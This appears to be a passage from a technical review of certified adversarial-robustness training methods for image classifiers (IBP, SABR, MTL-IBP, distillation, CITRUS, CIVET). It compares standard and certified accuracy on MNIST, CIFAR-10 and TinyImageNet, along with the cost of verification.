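| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.08 / 98.40 | 99.16 / 98.52 | 99.18 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
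| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 30.63 / 22.31 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the four certified accuracies differ by at most 0.16 points, although standard accuracy varies by almost six points. At 2/255, SABR's certified accuracy is still nearly eight points higher than IBP's. Retuning SABR raised its certified accuracy there by 0.77 points over the original result but lowered its standard accuracy by 1.38 points.

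The table also suggests that MTL-IBP had overtaken SABR, since both its standard and certified accuracy are higher in four of the five rows. The largest gap is on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is almost seven points higher. Much of that gap probably comes from SABR's settings, because the SABR network that De Palma and colleagues retrained had eight points higher standard accuracy.

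STAPS, which extends SABR, also runs an attack inside the network. IBP computes a box of activations after the early layers, and the attack searches this box for the activations that cause the highest loss at the output. The attack tends to underestimate that loss, which offsets part of IBP's overestimate, but it can pick activations that no input produces.

This added step helps little on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the better of TAPS and STAPS has 0.6 points higher certified accuracy than SABR but 0.8 points lower standard accuracy. At 8/255, SABR has higher certified and standard accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the attack inside the network adds 1.35 points of certified accuracy at the same standard accuracy. TAPS starts from the full ball rather than SABR's small box, so these figures don't isolate what STAPS adds to SABR.

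### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A comparison of single networks depends on which network each group chooses to report. For example, one SABR network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has 83.10% standard accuracy and 60.03% certified accuracy, while another has 79.90% and 64.49%. Against the same rival, the first might appear better on standard accuracy and the second on certified accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues compared the Pareto fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, giving each method the same search budget. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the search also varied the weight of the loss on clean images, a weight that recent work had usually set to zero.

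Where a front had more than five configurations, they grouped those with similar accuracies and ran αβ-CROWN on one from each group, chosen at random. They then rebuilt the front from the new certified accuracies. These are the two ends and the middle of each front on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, except that MTL-IBP's front on TinyImageNet had only two configurations:

| Benchmark | Training | Highest standard accuracy | Middle | Highest certified accuracy |
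|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 77.69 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 58.12 / 31.55 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
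| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 55.03 / 34.72 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 42.10 / 27.42 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | – | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 31.21 / 20.96 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
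| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 31.92 / 21.82 |

The search improved SABR considerably. Its middle network at 2/255 gains 2.7 points of standard accuracy and 1.3 points of certified accuracy over the original. On TinyImageNet, the network with the highest certified accuracy gains 11.8 and 8.4 points respectively, although the larger images may account for some of this. At 8/255, standard accuracy rises by 2.6 points and certified accuracy stays about the same.

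These gains come mainly from better settings, including much smaller λ values, rather than from the new codebase. SABR's original CIFAR-10 settings gave almost the same standard accuracy in the new codebase as before.

### Where SABR leads and where it doesn't

At 2/255, tuning IBP doesn't bring it close to SABR. The middle SABR network's standard accuracy is 6.7 points above the highest of any IBP network in the table, and its certified accuracy is 8.1 points above the highest. It also beats every CROWN-IBP network in the table, by at least 2.5 points in standard accuracy and 3.2 points in certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, SABR's lead over IBP and CROWN-IBP is at least as clear.

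Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR is best for high standard accuracy at small radii and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. The TinyImageNet results support this well. SABR's highest standard accuracy there is 2.5 points above MTL-IBP's, while its highest certified accuracy is 1.8 points lower.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only the first half of the conclusion is convincing. MTL-IBP's highest certified accuracy is 0.12 percentage points, or 12 images, above SABR's. Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it is above half a point.

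At 8/255, the older methods lead at high standard accuracy. There, the IBP network's standard accuracy is three points higher than that of the corresponding SABR network, and its certified accuracy is only 0.35 points lower. SABR does better at lower standard accuracy. At about 55% standard accuracy, its certified accuracy is 34.96%, compared with 34.72% for MTL-IBP and 33.77% for CROWN-IBP.

The search may have understated SABR's performance at this radius. When De Palma and colleagues chose λ on validation images, their SABR network reached 57.23% standard and 33.47% certified accuracy, both slightly better than the middle IBP network in the table. The differences are small, and De Palma and colleagues used a different verifier with a shorter time limit, but the result casts doubt on whether IBP is the better choice above 55% standard accuracy.

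None of these networks performs nearly as well as SortNet at 8/255. The SABR network with 54.93% standard accuracy is about level with SortNet's 54.84%, but its certified accuracy is 5.4 points lower. Kaulen and colleagues compared only IBP-based training, so their finding that progress has stalled at larger radii doesn't extend to other architectures.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the methods perform almost equally well. SABR reached 98.77% standard accuracy and 93.43% certified accuracy, and IBP reached 98.52% and 94.00%. Kaulen and colleagues present the SABR result as an improvement on an original certified accuracy of 92.98%, but Müller and colleagues reported 93.40%, so the gain is only 0.03 percentage points. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit on this benchmark and advise caution about any small improvements reported on it.

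### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues, like many others, chose settings on the test images, which probably makes the reported accuracies too high. With 300 trials per method, some settings will suit that test set by chance.

To check for this effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search, using a random fifth of the training images as a validation set to choose the settings and then measuring the networks on the test images. The new front was worse than the old one for all four methods at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated how well certified training generalizes.

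The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is harder to judge. If the final networks trained on only the remaining 80% of the images, some of the loss would come from having less data. De Palma and colleagues avoided this problem in their validation experiment by retraining on all the training images. Their SABR network at 2/255 scored about two points lower in standard accuracy and one point lower in certified accuracy than the middle network of the 2026 front. But their other settings came from earlier tuning, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect either.

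The bias should matter less for comparing the methods than for estimating accuracy on new images, since all four methods had the same number of trials on the same test images.

### The cost of verification

Verifying the SABR front for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took roughly seven times as long as finding it. The front had 11 networks, so each took about six days on one H100, a graphics processor for data centres. These are the times for SABR and IBP, with each job using one such processor:

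| Benchmark | Training | Search (hours) | Verification (hours) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 227 | 1,590 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 96 | 226 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 297 | 518 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 159 | 494 | 14 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 1,495 | 888 | 46 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 758 | 408 | 16 |

For SABR, the three benchmarks take about 5,000 hours in total, or seven months on a single processor. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that needing this much computing time could restrict this research to groups with large computing facilities.

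Shorter verification limits save a lot of time. On CIFAR-10, 100 seconds per image was enough to find most of the best configurations. TinyImageNet required 250 seconds, which halved SABR's total there to 445 hours. Running fewer search trials would also save time, but Kaulen and colleagues advise cutting the verification limit first, because some fronts were still improving after 75 trials per seed.

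The choice of verifier can also change which method looks best. Kaulen and colleagues summarize a front by its hypervolume, which with two accuracies is simply an area. It covers every pair of accuracies that at least one network on the front matches or beats. A single network with 80% standard and 60% certified accuracy, for example, has an area of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The columns for fast verifiers below show the areas at the end of the search, when only IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN had checked the networks. The other columns apply the same formula to the αβ-CROWN results in the earlier table:

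| Training | 2/255, fast verifiers | 2/255, αβ-CROWN | 8/255, fast verifiers | 8/255, αβ-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 0.475 | 0.535 | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.482 | 0.527 | 0.203 | 0.209 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.457 | 0.483 | 0.207 | 0.209 |
| IBP | 0.399 | 0.421 | 0.213 | 0.215 |

The αβ-CROWN areas are slightly too small because they are computed from only three networks per front. At 2/255, SABR is behind MTL-IBP with fast verifiers and ahead with αβ-CROWN. SABR gains more from complete verification than any other method at this radius, so someone who lacks the compute for complete verification has less reason to choose SABR.

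At 8/255, SABR has the smallest area with either kind of verifier. In the original tests by Müller and colleagues at that radius, the SABR network classified 35.70% of images correctly under attack and MN-BaB certified 35.25%, so better verification could add less than half a percentage point.

Kaulen and colleagues recommend that future work aim for networks that take little compute to verify. Longer time limits yield more certificates, but the training method contributes little to this gain.

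### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 train a network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. In AD-CERT, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduced in June, the teacher sees the clean image and the student sees an attacked version. The loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities) + α · IBP loss,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. Cross-entropy with a fixed label always rewards a larger lead for the right class. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target instead. If the teacher gives the right class 90% and one other class 10%, the student does best when the right class leads by ln 9, or about 2.2.

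CC-DIST, which De Palma introduced earlier in the year, makes the student match the teacher's internal features and adds the CC-IBP loss. The last column shows the SABR networks that Kaulen and colleagues chose for comparison with the 2023 results:

| Benchmark | CC-DIST | AD-CERT | SABR, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 81.96 / 64.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
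| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 40.61 / 28.86 |

The AD-CERT paper claims the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on all five benchmarks, but it compares AD-CERT with the *CTBENCH* versions of SABR and MTL-IBP. The claim does not hold on TinyImageNet when AD-CERT is compared with the retuned networks. SABR has higher standard and certified accuracy than AD-CERT on that dataset, and MTL-IBP has 2.5 points higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT with almost the same standard accuracy. AD-CERT still has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, by about half a point at 2/255 and 0.1 points at 8/255.

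CC-DIST performs closer to SABR, with both accuracies within 0.6 points of SABR's on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, it beats the middle network on SABR's front by 1.7 and 0.5 points. Distillation may therefore help a little, but Kaulen and colleagues didn't include it in their search, and it requires training a teacher first.

Such rankings are sensitive to the training setup. The AD-CERT paper reports a direct test of the two distillation methods, both trained with the same teacher and the settings already used for AD-CERT. CC-DIST's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's figure. The settings favoured AD-CERT, so the test doesn't establish that CC-DIST is the weaker method.

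The teachers also give an idea of how much standard accuracy is lost by training networks to be certifiable. Like the PGD networks described earlier, they are accurate but very hard to certify. The teacher for 8/255 classifies 73.55% of clean images correctly and withstands AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on 41.99%. The retuned SABR networks' standard accuracy is about 7 points lower than the teachers' at 2/255 and 19 points lower at 8/255.

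### Uses beyond the standard benchmarks

Certified training can also help networks that nobody intends to certify. Adversarial training with a one-step attack takes much less computation than with PGD, but at large radii it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to resist the one-step attack but abruptly loses its robustness to stronger ones. De Palma, Durand and colleagues found that a certified training loss could prevent this and, in some settings, make one-step training match multi-step training. They combined the attack with IBP bounds on the full ball, so their results are better evidence for the wider family of losses that includes SABR than for small boxes.

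Small boxes have a direct role in work on universal perturbations, where an attacker must add the same change to every image. In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) introduced a method called CITRUS, which handles each batch of training images in three steps:

1. It attacks every image separately and records the perturbation that each attack finds.
2. It adds each perturbation to all the other images in the batch and places a small box around every resulting point.
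3. It adds up the IBP losses of these boxes and updates the weights.

CITRUS never applies an image's own perturbation to that image. Xu and Singh reason that a perturbation that fools only one image is of little use to an attacker who needs a universal one. They prove that if the worst universal perturbation fools at least two images, training only has to cover perturbations that fool at least two. Like SABR's loss, the CITRUS loss is not a sound upper bound, because small boxes only approximate the set of harmful perturbations. CITRUS also needs more computation, since the number of boxes grows with the square of the batch size.

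To certify a network, Xu and Singh take five images at a time and compute a lower bound on how many it classifies correctly under the worst shared perturbation. The certified figures below are averages over the test set:

| Benchmark | SABR | CITRUS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.24 / 65.38 | 83.45 / 66.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.38 / 41.57 | 63.12 / 39.88 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.85 / 21.53 | 35.62 / 26.27 |

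On MNIST, CITRUS and SABR differ by less than 0.3 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CITRUS has almost 11 points higher standard accuracy than SABR and 1.7 points lower certified accuracy. When Xu and Singh also trained CITRUS on each image's own perturbation, its standard accuracy fell to 50.24%, below SABR's, and its certified accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Most of the gain in standard accuracy therefore comes from leaving that perturbation out.

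The comparison uses the 2023 SABR networks, and better tuning changes the results. An image with an ordinary certificate withstands every perturbation in the ball, including universal ones. The retuned SABR network on TinyImageNet has 40.61% standard and 28.86% certified accuracy, so its accuracy against universal perturbations is at least 28.86%. Both figures exceed the corresponding CITRUS figures, although the two groups may have used different image sizes. At 8/255, CITRUS still looks useful, since no retuned SABR network in the earlier table reaches 60% standard accuracy.

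Researchers have also tried small boxes on variational autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images. An encoder computes a mean and a standard deviation for each number in a random code, and a decoder turns a sample of the code back into an image. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* presents a method called CIVET, which uses IBP to bound the means and standard deviations over all allowed inputs. CIVET then finds a box of codes that contains a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%, for every allowed input. A second round of IBP through the decoder bounds the reconstruction error for every code in that box.

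On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CIVET on the full ball lowered the certified mean squared error to 0.0153, compared with 0.0760 for adversarial training and 0.2098 for standard training. The error on clean images rose from 0.0041 with standard training to 0.0062. Using the small adversarial box described earlier removed over a third of that increase.
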